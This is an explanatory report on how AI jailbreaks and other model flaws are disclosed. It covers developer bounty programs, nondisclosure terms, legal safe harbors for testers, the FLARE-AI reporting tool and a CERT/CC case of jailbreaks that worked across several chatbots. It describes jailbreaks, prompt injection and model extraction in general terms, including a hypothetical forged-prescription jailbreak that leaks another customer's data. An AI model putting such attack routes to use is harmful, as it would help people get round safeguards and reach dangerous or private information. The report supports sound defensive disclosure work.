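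Anthropic requires testers to keep weapons findings secret but allows them to publish hacking findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference, since Anthropic badly needed to show the government a credible process for cyber jailbreaks. The timing fits their explanation, as Quartz (2026) reported the new program together with other measures that Anthropic promised after the suspension, including an industry-wide scale for rating jailbreaks and earlier access to some models for government partners. But the subjects differ too. Security specialists are used to publishing vulnerabilities, which defenders use to repair their systems, whereas most readers of a published route to weapons instructions would have nothing to repair.

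### The other developers

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI explicitly exclude jailbreaks and other problems with model content from their disclosure programs, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google instead relies on feedback tools inside its products, which the two tried. A thumbs-down button lets the user label an answer as offensive or unsafe, or report a harmful action, but the user gets no receipt and can't track the complaint. Google also has a form for legal problems, where it asks why the content is unlawful in the user's country and warns that it may take no action.

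Neither tool has room to explain a method. A researcher could flag one bad answer but not tell Google that the same technique works on fifty other requests. SpaceXAI does have a mailbox for model issues, but Barton-Cooper got only an automatic reply when he used it.

Piao and colleagues found that Microsoft publishes a separate severity table for AI flaws and had revised its AI terms more often than any other company in their sample, mostly to adjust rewards. A jailbreak in Copilot can still go unrewarded, because Microsoft refers flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, which excludes general jailbreaks from its public bounties.

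Huawei's disclosure policy did not mention AI in 2025. The company may still accept reports of AI flaws, but a finder cannot know that beforehand. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, did not mention AI either, yet it fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection.

Outside grades are little help in choosing between these companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has graded developers' safety practices since 2024, looked at disclosure and bounties in its Summer 2026 index. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the institute gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. OpenAI and Anthropic have a proper route for reporting jailbreaks and Google doesn't, so the grade must depend largely on other things.

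### How common the exclusion is

The Edinburgh study shows how the wider industry treats these reports. Piao and colleagues took their 264 companies from the market research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories. They looked for disclosure policies in the standard security files on company websites, on bounty platforms and through search engines, then checked the companies' own sites. They collected 168 policy documents.

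They searched the documents for AI-related terms and sorted 422 passages by theme, all from the 48 policies that addressed AI flaws. Two researchers first classified the same 100 passages separately and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce). The team also used archived copies to trace 205 changes to the AI terms between 2018 and 2025.

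The January 2026 revision did not change the main results, including that 36% of companies had no channel and 18% mentioned AI flaws. Only 11 policies named jailbreaks, and 3 of those accepted reports of them. Of the 14 policies that named prompt injection, 10 accepted reports of it, as did 9 of the 10 that named model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it. Companies were much more willing to accept reports of attacks on their customers or their property than reports of users getting a model to misbehave.

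Among companies that provide models, only 8% had no channel and 48% addressed AI flaws, so the 36% figure is a poor guide to the large developers. Makers of data science and machine learning platforms were the most likely to lack a channel, and 68% of them had none.

Piao and colleagues also sorted the companies by attitude. They counted 46 that explained how they handle AI flaws, 115 with a policy or contact that did not address AI, and 103 that they called restrictive. Seven of the restrictive companies refused AI reports outright, and the rest had no channel. Google and Meta were among nine "active supporters", a group defined by having detailed rules about AI flaws, even if those rules excluded some kinds. Their inclusion is therefore consistent with Barton-Cooper and Gleave's description of them.

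Low pay was seldom the obstacle to reporting AI flaws. Of 33 bounties with public rates for these flaws, 20 used the same scale as for other vulnerabilities, 9 paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and 4 paid less. A finder whose report is in scope can usually expect at least the pay a conventional flaw would earn.

Three acceptances out of eleven is a small sample, and it is already somewhat dated because the researchers followed policies only until August 2025, before OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty and Anthropic's cyber program existed. They also could not see inside private bounties, through which OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks. Their figure measures what an outsider would find in a public policy, which is what most finders need to know.

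### Why companies leave jailbreaks out

The reasons companies in the study most often gave for excluding a type of AI flaw were that it had no demonstrable impact (eight companies) and that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Google's policy excludes jailbreaks because a jailbreak "impacts a user's own session" and because preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible.

The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session comes from conventional security, where people who break only into their own accounts have usually harmed nobody. It is reasonable when someone coaxes a chatbot into telling rude jokes, but weak when the answer helps the user hurt other people. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that they can design explosives and plan attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks.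 OpenAI and Anthropic evidently accept the point for biology, since they pay for universal jailbreaks there and would have no reason to if only the tester were affected.

The other objection, which OpenAI made in 2023, is that a jailbreak has no discrete fix. Google maintains that the work "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defensive methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. These positions could both be true, because blocking one class of jailbreaks is worthwhile even if a new one appears later.

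The difficulty of fixing a flaw completely is a better argument against paying bounties than against accepting reports. If dozens of jailbreaks exploit the same weakness, a company may reasonably refuse to pay for each one, but it would still learn something from reading them. Anthropic's mailbox works roughly this way.

Meta's policy also excludes AI findings that "cannot consistently be reproduced". Concern about unreliable findings is fair, but a company can address it by setting a minimum reproduction rate, as OpenAI did for prompt injection.

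Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect a legal motive, though no developer has given it as a reason. A written record that a company knew about a danger could help someone sue it, so its lawyers may prefer that it not acknowledge reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a 2024 warning to this effect by legal scholars, and point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill limiting developers' liability for mass harm, though it later retreated from that position. The testimony is good evidence that OpenAI cares about liability, but it doesn't show that any developer has ignored a jailbreak for that reason.

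They go too far when they write that a researcher who is outside the bounties, or who will not sign an agreement, has nowhere safe to send a weapons-related jailbreak. Anthropic's public policies invite anyone to send jailbreaks by email. Their complaint about what happens afterward is more convincing, since the sender gets no published criteria and no clear promise of review. In their experience, a finding often reached the right team only because they knew someone on it.

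### The dispute over nondisclosure agreements

A nondisclosure agreement can stop a tester from publishing a working weapons jailbreak that anyone could use until the developer blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that this danger is real. But an embargo of a few months, which is customary in software security, would cover the same period and then end. The bounty agreements have no such limit. OpenAI's covers every prompt, answer, finding and message, and Anthropic's continues after the company has resolved the flaw.

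Some permanent secrecy is defensible. Correct instructions for making a weapon remain dangerous after the model stops giving them, and a prompt that one developer has blocked may still work on another developer's model. The agreement Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would keep harmful answers and full prompts confidential but let testers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Testers could also notify governments and any other developer whose model has the flaw.

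The remaining disagreement is fairly narrow, and part of it is whether a tester may ever tell the public that a safeguard failed, how badly it failed, and how long the repair took. Even a general account could hint at where to look for the next weakness, but customers and legislators have few other ways to learn how well the safeguards work. A developer also has an interest in keeping its failures private, so it is a poor sole judge of when to allow disclosure.

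The other part concerns developers whose models share the flaw, and silence towards them could leave people exposed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it legally ambiguous whether a tester who finds a jailbreak in one company's bounty may warn a competitor whose model is also vulnerable. But under its general policy, Anthropic asks finders to report separately to every affected company and promises never to restrict reports of similar flaws elsewhere. It is unclear whether that promise overrides the agreement for its weapons bounty. The cyber program expressly permits such reports.

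The agreements may also put off the people the bounties are meant to attract. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 biology bounty, users of the forum Hacker News objected that participants had no recourse if the company rejected a submission. One wrote that the subject was close to their interests but the agreement was a lot to ask. A few forum comments cannot show how many qualified testers stay away.

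Testers who avoid the confidential bounties can publish their findings on social media, as many jailbreakers already do, or sell them. Anthropic has argued that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious finder might turn to the black market. The bounties therefore do some good even on their current terms. Better terms would probably attract more testers, and OpenAI and Anthropic could offer such terms without letting anyone publish a dangerous prompt.

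### Which channel to use

An expert invited to a confidential bounty has the most bargaining power before signing. The expert should ask, and get answers in writing, about whether the agreement covers earlier work and tests on other companies' models, whether it allows warning another developer or a government, and what the expert may publish after a fix. This is especially important for someone who already has a jailbreak that works on two developers' models, because submitting it to one program could bring it under that program's agreement.

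The bounty offers experts who accept its terms a defined target, the prospect of substantial pay and sometimes access to unreleased safeguards. An expert who declines the terms can send a Claude jailbreak to Anthropic's mailbox instead. The open program accepts cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 without an agreement, but someone testing a later Claude model should first check that the program covers it.

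An unaffiliated researcher should first ask who the flaw could harm. A flaw that exposes other people's accounts or data should go to the developer's security bounty, which pays the most. OpenAI, for example, also credits the finder in its published advisory if asked. A prompt injection against one of OpenAI's agents should go to the company's Safety Bug Bounty.

Where to report a finding that is only a jailbreak depends on its subject and the developer. If it concerns biological weapons, the researcher can apply to OpenAI's or Anthropic's private bounty. OpenAI's application requires information only about the applicant and should not include the finding. A researcher who is turned down, or whose jailbreak concerns another subject, can report it to Anthropic's mailbox if it affects Claude. For OpenAI's models, the remaining options are the case-by-case clause of the Safety Bug Bounty and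 whatever form the company currently provides for model behavior.

Choosing a channel is harder at Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. If a company offers only a feedback button or a general address, the researcher can first describe the type of flaw and how serious it is, and ask for a secure way to send the prompt. The researcher should keep a dated copy of this message. A company's safe harbor for security research may not cover tests of model behavior.

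An ordinary user needs to do much less. The pharmacy's customer need only tell the pharmacy. Someone using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini directly can flag the answer with the product's feedback button, and can also write to the developer if the answer seems dangerous and the developer has a suitable address. Users don't need to repeat the request or push the model further to see what else it will reveal.

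Anthropic also accepts reports of universal jailbreaks that other people have posted on social media or public forums, if the jailbreaks draw out information about biological threats. A user who finds one can send a link to the post without trying the jailbreak or sharing it further.

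## Legal risks for testers and safe harbors

A company can welcome a report but object to how the tester found the flaw. Jailbreaking a model nearly always breaks the developer's usage policy, and using a flaw to get into someone else's account may be a crime. A safe harbor is a promise or legal rule that protects good-faith testers from account bans, lawsuits or prosecution. A tester who only types prompts usually runs a smaller legal risk, but may also have less protection, because companies wrote most of their safe harbors for conventional security research.

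### What a tester risks

The risks depend largely on whether the tester sends prompts from their own account or gets into systems that are closed to them.

| Risk | Prompting a public model | Entering accounts, files or servers | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account suspension | Yes | Yes | Any company that provides the account |
| Breach of contract | Yes, if the terms forbid the prompts | Yes, if the tester accepted terms | The company whose terms they are |
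| Computer misuse law | Unclear, but a weaker case | Yes, without permission | The company or a prosecutor |
| Copyright law on technical locks | Seldom | Yes, if the tester bypasses a lock on copyrighted material | The company; a prosecutor in some cases |
| Criminal law on illegal content | Yes, if the output is itself illegal | Yes, if the tester obtains such material | A prosecutor |

Suspending a tester's account is the easiest penalty for a company to impose, because it doesn't have to go to court. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (red teaming means testing a system by attacking it), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended accounts most often. It repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating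 whether its images copied existing works, without warning or explanation. Lost subscription fees soon add up to hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

These cases come from the researchers and their colleagues, who withheld most details to protect the people involved. They show that suspensions happen, but not how often. According to the same source, OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. Even so, a researcher who needs their OpenAI account for other work has a lot to lose. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) describes the possibility of a ban as an implicit threat against people who demonstrate safety flaws.

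A usage policy is part of the terms of service, so sending a prompt it forbids is also a breach of contract. A company that sued over twenty test prompts would probably struggle to show much loss. Midjourney nevertheless warned in its terms that if a user's deliberate copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

Illegal content is a separate problem because no company can authorize it. In some countries, knowingly asking a model for certain material can be a crime even during a test, particularly with image and video generators. The rule against producing child sexual abuse material to test a model therefore applies whatever a developer promises. Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue clear guidelines for testing models that can generate illegal content and, where appropriate, to create safe harbors for such testing.

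### Computer misuse law in the United States

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue.

Someone who uses a flaw in the pharmacy's assistant to enter another customer's account is plainly at risk. The risk is less clear for someone who jailbreaks a chatbot from their own account, because they have permission to send messages and the jailbreak changes only the answers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorized access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they merely misuse access they properly have. This helps the jailbreaker, but the Court left open whether a contract alone can put something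 off limits.

Longpre and colleagues think a developer could still try to sue over access that it did not intend. They point out that OpenAI, defending itself against a copyright suit by the *New York Times*, alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. The allegation is not a ruling, but it shows that a large developer was willing to describe testing as hacking.

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an AI agent that can act on Amazon's site. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from the researcher-protection project disclose.io, the court reasoned that the user who directs an agent, not the company that made it, is probably the one accessing the site. A tester who uses an agent to probe a model can therefore expect to be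 held responsible for what the agent does. The court's reasoning covers only the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law, so Amazon can still pursue its contract claims.

Researchers' main protection from prosecution is a 2022 Justice Department policy that tells federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, must try to avoid harming anyone, and must use the findings mainly to improve security or safety.

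That definition fits a tester who finds a way to extract other customers' prescriptions, but it fits less well for one who checks whether Spanish-speaking customers get vaguer warnings about side effects, because nobody's security is at stake. HackerOne, the platform that hosts Anthropic's bounty, asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

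The policy also leaves companies free to sue, and the department can change it without Congress. A presidential memorandum of August 12, 2026 did not fix either problem. It lets vetted private companies carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups, but *Policy Pulse* notes that it neither amends the CFAA nor mentions good-faith research.

### The 2024 copyright decision and the next round

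Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Software is a copyrighted work, so researchers worried that getting around an AI system's safeguards might violate the section. Companies can sue over violations, and a willful violation for commercial advantage or private financial gain can be a crime.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can adopt temporary exemptions from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on bypassing access controls, on the advice of the Copyright Office. One existing exemption covers good-faith security research on computer programs. In the last round, petitioners asked for another to cover research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, including biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output.

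The Librarian of Congress refused the proposed exemption for AI security research in October 2024. Shira Perlmutter, head of the Copyright Office, had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. She thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to act. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office stressed in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) that the decision was not a judgment on the research itself.

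The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the final rule's clarification that common techniques for this research do not in themselves violate section 1201, which helps people who only send prompts. But an exemption would not have stopped a developer from closing a researcher's account, which was the more immediate threat.

HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* explains that the petition also failed for lack of evidence that section 1201 had significantly deterred AI researchers. The evidence that legal risk in general deters people is better. In a study published by Lawfare, security researchers described abandoning projects and withholding findings, and some kept a stock of vulnerabilities they were afraid to report. The study does not show how much of this fear came from section 1201, and conventional security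 researchers often enter systems that a person prompting a chatbot never touches.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises on these exemptions, had disagreed with the Copyright Office. NTIA (2024) later pointed out that the process could not address new problems before 2027.

That round has begun. In a notice of October 28, 2026, the Copyright Office said it intended to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for medical device repair, whose renewal drew serious opposition. The security research exemption, which four petitions sought to renew, should therefore continue until October 2030 if the Librarian agrees. The office grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions, along with the medical device dispute, into ten classes. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026),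 supporters must file evidence by December 7, 2026, opponents by February 22, 2027, and replies are due on March 22. Until the round ends, AI testers have no exemption of their own, though they do have the 2024 clarification.

### Britain and Latvia

Section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes unauthorized access to a computer an offense. An amendment before the House of Lords in 2026 would require the government to report within 12 months on whether good-faith researchers need a statutory defense. The amendment has sponsors from several parties, but the committee adjourned on September 3 without reaching it, according to *Policy Pulse*. Adopting the amendment would not itself protect researchers, because a further law would be needed to create the defense.

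Latvia's Ministry of Defence went further in July 2026, when it proposed a legal right to look for vulnerabilities in the systems of essential and important service providers and operators of critical infrastructure. Researchers could access only the data their search required, and organizations could not use the terms of their own disclosure programs to narrow the right to search. The draft would cover an AI developer only if it belonged to one of the regulated groups. It concerns security vulnerabilities, so a jailbreak that produces bad medical advice would probably fall outside it.

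*Policy Pulse* objects that the Latvian draft makes protection depend on outcomes instead of intentions. A careful tester who followed the rules could still lose protection because a fragile system crashed. By contrast, the model clause in the disclosure guide from CISA and its partners requires only a good-faith effort to comply. The ministry's explanatory note says that permitted access would not be a crime, but the draft leaves the criminal law unchanged, and the note does not bind prosecutors or courts.

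### The 2024 proposal

Because the law only partly protects AI testers, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue them or suspend their accounts for testing. Both promises would cover tests for any model behavior that the usage policy forbids, so testers could look for bias or dangerous medical advice as well as security holes.

Under the legal promise, a developer would not sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure rules. It would treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, give up claims under section 1201, and waive any terms of use that prohibited the research. If somebody else sued the tester, the developer would make it known that the research was in good faith.

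Under the account promise, which the proposal calls a technical safe harbor, the developer would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for such research. It could not restrict research merely because the results might hurt the company. It would also have to offer a research access program with independent review, an open appeals process, and reinstatement for researchers it had wrongly suspended. Longpre and colleagues reviewed seven developers and found evidence of an appeals process at only three: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

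Testers would also have to test only the systems a developer had listed, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would have to avoid disrupting services, and stop and report at once if they came across other people's data.

Longpre and colleagues treat one condition of the legal promise as the most important: the company must not be the sole judge of whether a tester acted in good faith. If a dispute reached court, a judge would look at what the tester had done. Independent reviewers would ideally handle disputes over accounts, because few researchers would sue to recover a chatbot subscription.

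### What companies have adopted

Before the proposal was published, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues welcomed the change but found the scope ambiguous. It is unclear, for example, whether an employee of the pharmacy who tests a jailbreak is doing academic research.

In January 2026, HackerOne offered a standard text, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, to exempt the research from terms that would interfere with it, and to support the researcher if a third party makes a claim. In HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, the company also promises not to report the researcher for this work. The framework covers probing model behavior and trying to get past safeguards, which HackerOne's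 older statement for security research did not clearly include.

According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, new programs get the older statement by default, but a company must turn on the AI version itself. A badge on the program's page shows testers that it applies, and the company can withdraw only through HackerOne's staff. HackerOne (2026) named no adopters in its launch announcement. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but a company can run a bounty on the platform without adopting the AI statement.

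HackerOne accepts much of the 2024 argument about good faith. It says a company should not decide alone whether a tester acted in good faith, or withdraw protection afterward. If the company and the tester disagree, HackerOne says they should look to best practices and standards, but it does not say who should settle the dispute. An independent panel like the one Cattell and colleagues proposed for disputed flaws could do so.

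Adopting the statement also does not change a program's scope. If a company displays the badge but lists jailbreaks as out of scope, a tester could reasonably conclude either that jailbreak testing is protected or that it isn't, and should ask the company before starting.

### Anthropic's clause in detail

The protection a bounty policy gives testers depends heavily on its wording, as Anthropic's policy from May 2026 shows. Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith for anyone who follows the policy and agrees to its research guidelines, even without a university post or an invitation. But it reserves "final and sole discretion for whether you are acting in good faith". Longpre and colleagues criticized the same words in 2024, when Meta also used them.

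The guidelines concern tests of Anthropic's own systems, and the program excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic has a separate mailbox for jailbreaks, but inviting people to report them protects testers less than promising not to suspend them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that researchers may not feel safe reporting jailbreaks, because the usage policy forbids the testing and the safe harbor may not apply to it. Someone who jailbreaks Claude Fable 5 to get hacking help is in a better position, because Anthropic openly asks for those findings in its cyber program.

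Anthropic's separate disclosure policy sets conditions that suit software better than models. According to CyberScoop, researchers must test only to find a reportable vulnerability and do only what is "minimally required" to prove it exists. One successful attempt may be enough to prove a software flaw, but a tester measuring how often a model fails may need a hundred attempts. A monitoring system could flag a hundred requests for forged prescriptions as abuse. Anthropic could solve this by stating how many trials a tester may run.

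Neither policy gives anyone permission to test the pharmacy's website, even if its assistant runs on Claude.

### Would attackers claim the same protection?

The main objection to safe harbors is that attackers would use them as an excuse. A person who asks a model for help with explosives can claim to be doing research, and a researcher's prompts may look the same.

The risk that malicious users would claim protection is a weak argument against a legal safe harbor. Longpre and colleagues follow an earlier proposal for social media research, which based protection on the researcher's conduct rather than identity. Testers would have to show afterward that they had followed the rules. Someone who sold a jailbreak or used it to hurt people could not do that, and prosecutors could bring charges regardless of the developer's promise. The threat of a lawsuit over terms of service probably deters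 few serious criminals.

The objection is stronger against the promise about accounts. If a developer leaves a suspicious account open during review, the user can keep asking the model questions. Even if reviewers find bad faith three weeks later, the user will still have any instructions the model has already given.

Registration deals with this by identifying testers before they start. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and nonprofits could approve researchers and give them access keys. The developer could trace any misuse of a key to the organization that issued it, and that organization would be responsible. Meta has already shared social media data with researchers in a similar way, through the University of Michigan. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might choose only a few partners and leave out its critics.

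OpenAI's vetting for cybersecurity work suggests that registration is practical. Only users approved for its strictest tier can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completes 95% of advanced cybersecurity requests, compared with 1.5% for the standard model with safeguards, according to *Policy Pulse*. However, the program provides access to a tool and does not protect people who test safeguards. *Policy Pulse* also criticizes OpenAI for not having published its eligibility criteria by early September 2026, and says that private vetting tends to exclude independent researchers.

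Testers without an institution need a fair way to appeal account suspensions. A developer could let its automatic systems suspend a suspicious account, then have an independent reviewer decide whether to restore it. This would fit the 2024 proposal, in which the developer promises reasonable efforts and reinstatement but can keep its defenses on. A researcher might lose a few days' work, but an attacker would gain almost nothing. Registration makes most sense for weapons and other subjects where a single answer could be dangerous, while an appeal should be enough for most other testing.

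### Why one company's promise is not enough

A developer can waive its own right to sue and decide not to close accounts on its own service, but it cannot waive anyone else's rights. HackerOne's AI statement therefore applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls.

Suppose a researcher tests the forged-prescription jailbreak on the pharmacy's website. The developer of the underlying model has adopted both promises in full. The researcher sends the prompt twenty times from her own customer account, and on the ninth attempt the assistant also displays another customer's prescription.

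The pharmacy never agreed to the test, and its terms may forbid it. It now has a possible data breach to investigate, so it could close her account, sue her or call the police. The developer's statement that she acted in good faith might help her in court, but it would not end the case.

The assistant connects to the model through the pharmacy's account, so the cloud host sees twenty requests for forged prescriptions coming from that account. If the host suspends it, the assistant goes offline for every customer because of a test the pharmacy knew nothing about. The developer's promise of reinstatement would not cover an account with another company.

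A prosecutor could investigate how the researcher came to see the other customer's prescription. The developer's permission covers only its own computers, and the prescription came from the pharmacy's. If the pharmacy is in Ireland, the US Justice Department's policy does not bind prosecutors there. The researcher's best defense is that she did not seek the data, stopped when she saw it and reported it immediately. Continuing to the twentieth attempt would weaken that defense considerably.

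GitHub, which hosts software code, reduces the risk that researchers in its bounty program will face legal action from other affected companies. Before sharing the substance of a report with such a company, GitHub notifies the researcher and gets the company's commitment not to take legal action. It shares the researcher's name only with the researcher's written permission. An AI developer could do the same before telling a deployer about a flaw in the deployer's product.

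The researcher could have avoided most of the trouble by first testing the model on its own through her developer account, where the developer's promises apply. To test the website as well, she needs written permission from the pharmacy, which should check the host's terms and warn the host before she begins.

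## Reporting a flaw that affects several developers

Suppose the researcher tries the forged-prescription jailbreak on two more developers' models, and it works on both. The flaw is transferable, and she now has three companies to tell, each with its own form and rules about scope and secrecy. Researchers with such flaws have asked Longpre and colleagues where to report them, and the answer was often several places, each requiring different information. MIT estimates that filling in the forms to notify a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

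She can't rely on the first developer to warn its competitors, and a private bounty's nondisclosure agreement may stop her from warning them herself.

It is also harder for the tester to decide when to publish. If the first developer blocks the jailbreak within a week and she then publishes it, readers can use it against the two models that are still vulnerable. If she waits for the slowest developer, customers of all three may hear nothing for months.

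Transferable flaws seem to be common. 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty program for generative AI, lists 31 disclosures in its public index, and 29 of the titles begin with "Multiple Model". 0DIN accepts only flaws in widely used models and chooses which ones to publish, so the list is not a random sample. Still, anyone who finds a jailbreak in one model has good reason to suspect that it works on others.

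### Twelve reporting systems compared

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Four belong to developers (two at OpenAI and one each at Anthropic and Google). Three belong to security organizations: CERT/CC, CISA and the nonprofit MITRE, which runs ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI. The other five are 0DIN, three public databases and a reporting framework from the OECD, an intergovernmental organization.

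The forms have between 7 fields (OpenAI's security bounty) and 53 (MITRE ATLAS). Only 3 of the 12 systems let a reporter stay anonymous, and 9 offer a way to make the report public. Eight, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI's security bounty, have some process for sharing reports with other affected parties, so missing procedures alone do not explain the lack of sharing between competitors.

In the summer of 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, mostly in North America and Europe, who disagreed about how detailed a report form should be. People who receive reports wanted detail, while security researchers warned that too many required fields would put reporters off. The researchers also expected near-identical reports, with only small changes to a prompt, to flood any popular system. Sending every report to many recipients could make that worse.

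### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI, the open-source tool that came out of this study, lets a reporter write one report and send it to several organizations. Its form has eight steps. In the first, the reporter states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which the tool does not accept.

The researcher with the prescription jailbreak would answer no, yes and no. FLARE-AI would then treat her submission as a vulnerability report and show her the questions for that type. Other answers lead to a report of a hazard, a security incident or a real-world incident. She must complete six fields and can complete up to 30. When she selects the three affected models, the tool shows her the usage policies that the flaw may violate.

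The tool accepts every kind of flaw, so someone could use the same form to report that an assistant gives vaguer warnings in Spanish. Longpre and colleagues take this approach from a 2025 proposal by many of the same researchers.

In the last step, the researcher downloads the report and chooses who should get it. FLARE-AI preselects recipients based on her answers: the developers of the models she named, coordinators if the flaw is a security one, and incident databases if harm has occurred. She can change the selection, or send nothing and handle the report herself. By default, the tool keeps no copy.

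The report comes in two machine-readable formats, JSON and JSON-LD. Both label each piece of information, so a developer's software can read the model version or the planned publication date without a person retyping it. JSON-LD also records how the pieces are connected, such as which company's product a version belongs to. FLARE-AI can convert reports for CERT/CC, CISA, the CVE list and AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities.

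Labels on flaw reports are reliable only if the answers behind them are accurate. A sample report by Longpre and colleagues, about extracting part of OpenAI's models, gives testing as the method of discovery but also marks the case as a real-world incident that has caused harm. A database that sorted reports by the incident label could count an experiment as an attack.

FLARE-AI opened to the public on July 1, 2026 as a demonstration, and at launch it delivered reports to only a few organizations. One was CERT/CC, which receives the reports through VINCE, the system it uses to handle cases with vendors. According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC staff review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies.

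Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases reporting, speeds up triage or gets more flaws fixed. In the trials so far, security researchers used prototypes to refile flaws they had already found. This showed where the form confused them, but not what recipients would do with the reports. The tool can help the researcher reach three developers, but it can't yet trace the flaw into products that depend on their models, such as those of pharmacies and banks that pay to use them. Longpre and colleagues leave that problem for later work.

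### A test case from 2025

CERT/CC tried to coordinate the disclosure of transferable jailbreaks before FLARE-AI existed. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025, VU#667211) covers two that David Kuszmar and Jacob Liddle reported. Both worked with almost identical wording on ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's model. The first also worked on Meta AI.

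CERT/CC published the note on April 25, 2025. Its vendor records show the following.

| Company | Date notified | Days before publication | Statement on record | Status on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | March 6 | 50 | Yes, dated March 27 | Not affected by the first jailbreak; unknown for the second |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | March 6 | 50 | None | Unknown |
| Meta | March 18 | 38 | None | Unknown |
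| X, for Grok | April 8 | 17 | None | Unknown |
| Microsoft | No record | – | No record | No record |

CERT/CC notified the first five companies 33 days before it notified X, so X had about a third as long to prepare for the same publication date. The note gives no reason for the gap. Microsoft may have heard about the jailbreaks some other way, but the note doesn't show that.

DeepSeek gave the only recorded answer. The example it received appeared to show the model disclosing "internal parameters" and its standing instructions. DeepSeek concluded that the model had invented both, so no real information had leaked. It called the finding a traditional jailbreak, not a vulnerability in the system's architecture, and said it would keep improving its protections.

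DeepSeek may well be right about the leak, since chatbots often invent such details. But it conceded in its answer that the prompt got past the safeguards, which was the main complaint. An ordinary jailbreak is still a flaw under Longpre and colleagues' definition. CERT/CC nevertheless recorded DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak, even though the text of the same note lists DeepSeek among the services affected by both.

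The note also doesn't show who fixed anything. CERT/CC wrote that "various affected vendors" had provided statements and altered their services, but it named none of them. The companies with blank entries may still have responded to the report. The vendor record in CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), published that January, also shows no statement from OpenAI, yet CERT/CC quotes an OpenAI spokesperson in the same note and reports that the company had mitigated the jailbreak.

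The machine-readable version of VU#667211 is more misleading. Its format allows only two statuses, "known affected" and "known not affected", so the file that CERT/CC generated from these records lists only one vendor, DeepSeek, and marks it as not affected. A deployer whose security software read only that file would find no affected companies. FLARE-AI's machine-readable reports will not solve this problem unless somebody also records how each developer responded in a usable form.

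The case shows that one coordinator can reach most of the large developers and give the public a dated warning. But a customer choosing between those developers' models would not have learned which ones were safer after April 25.

### Coordinators, brokers and sharing agreements

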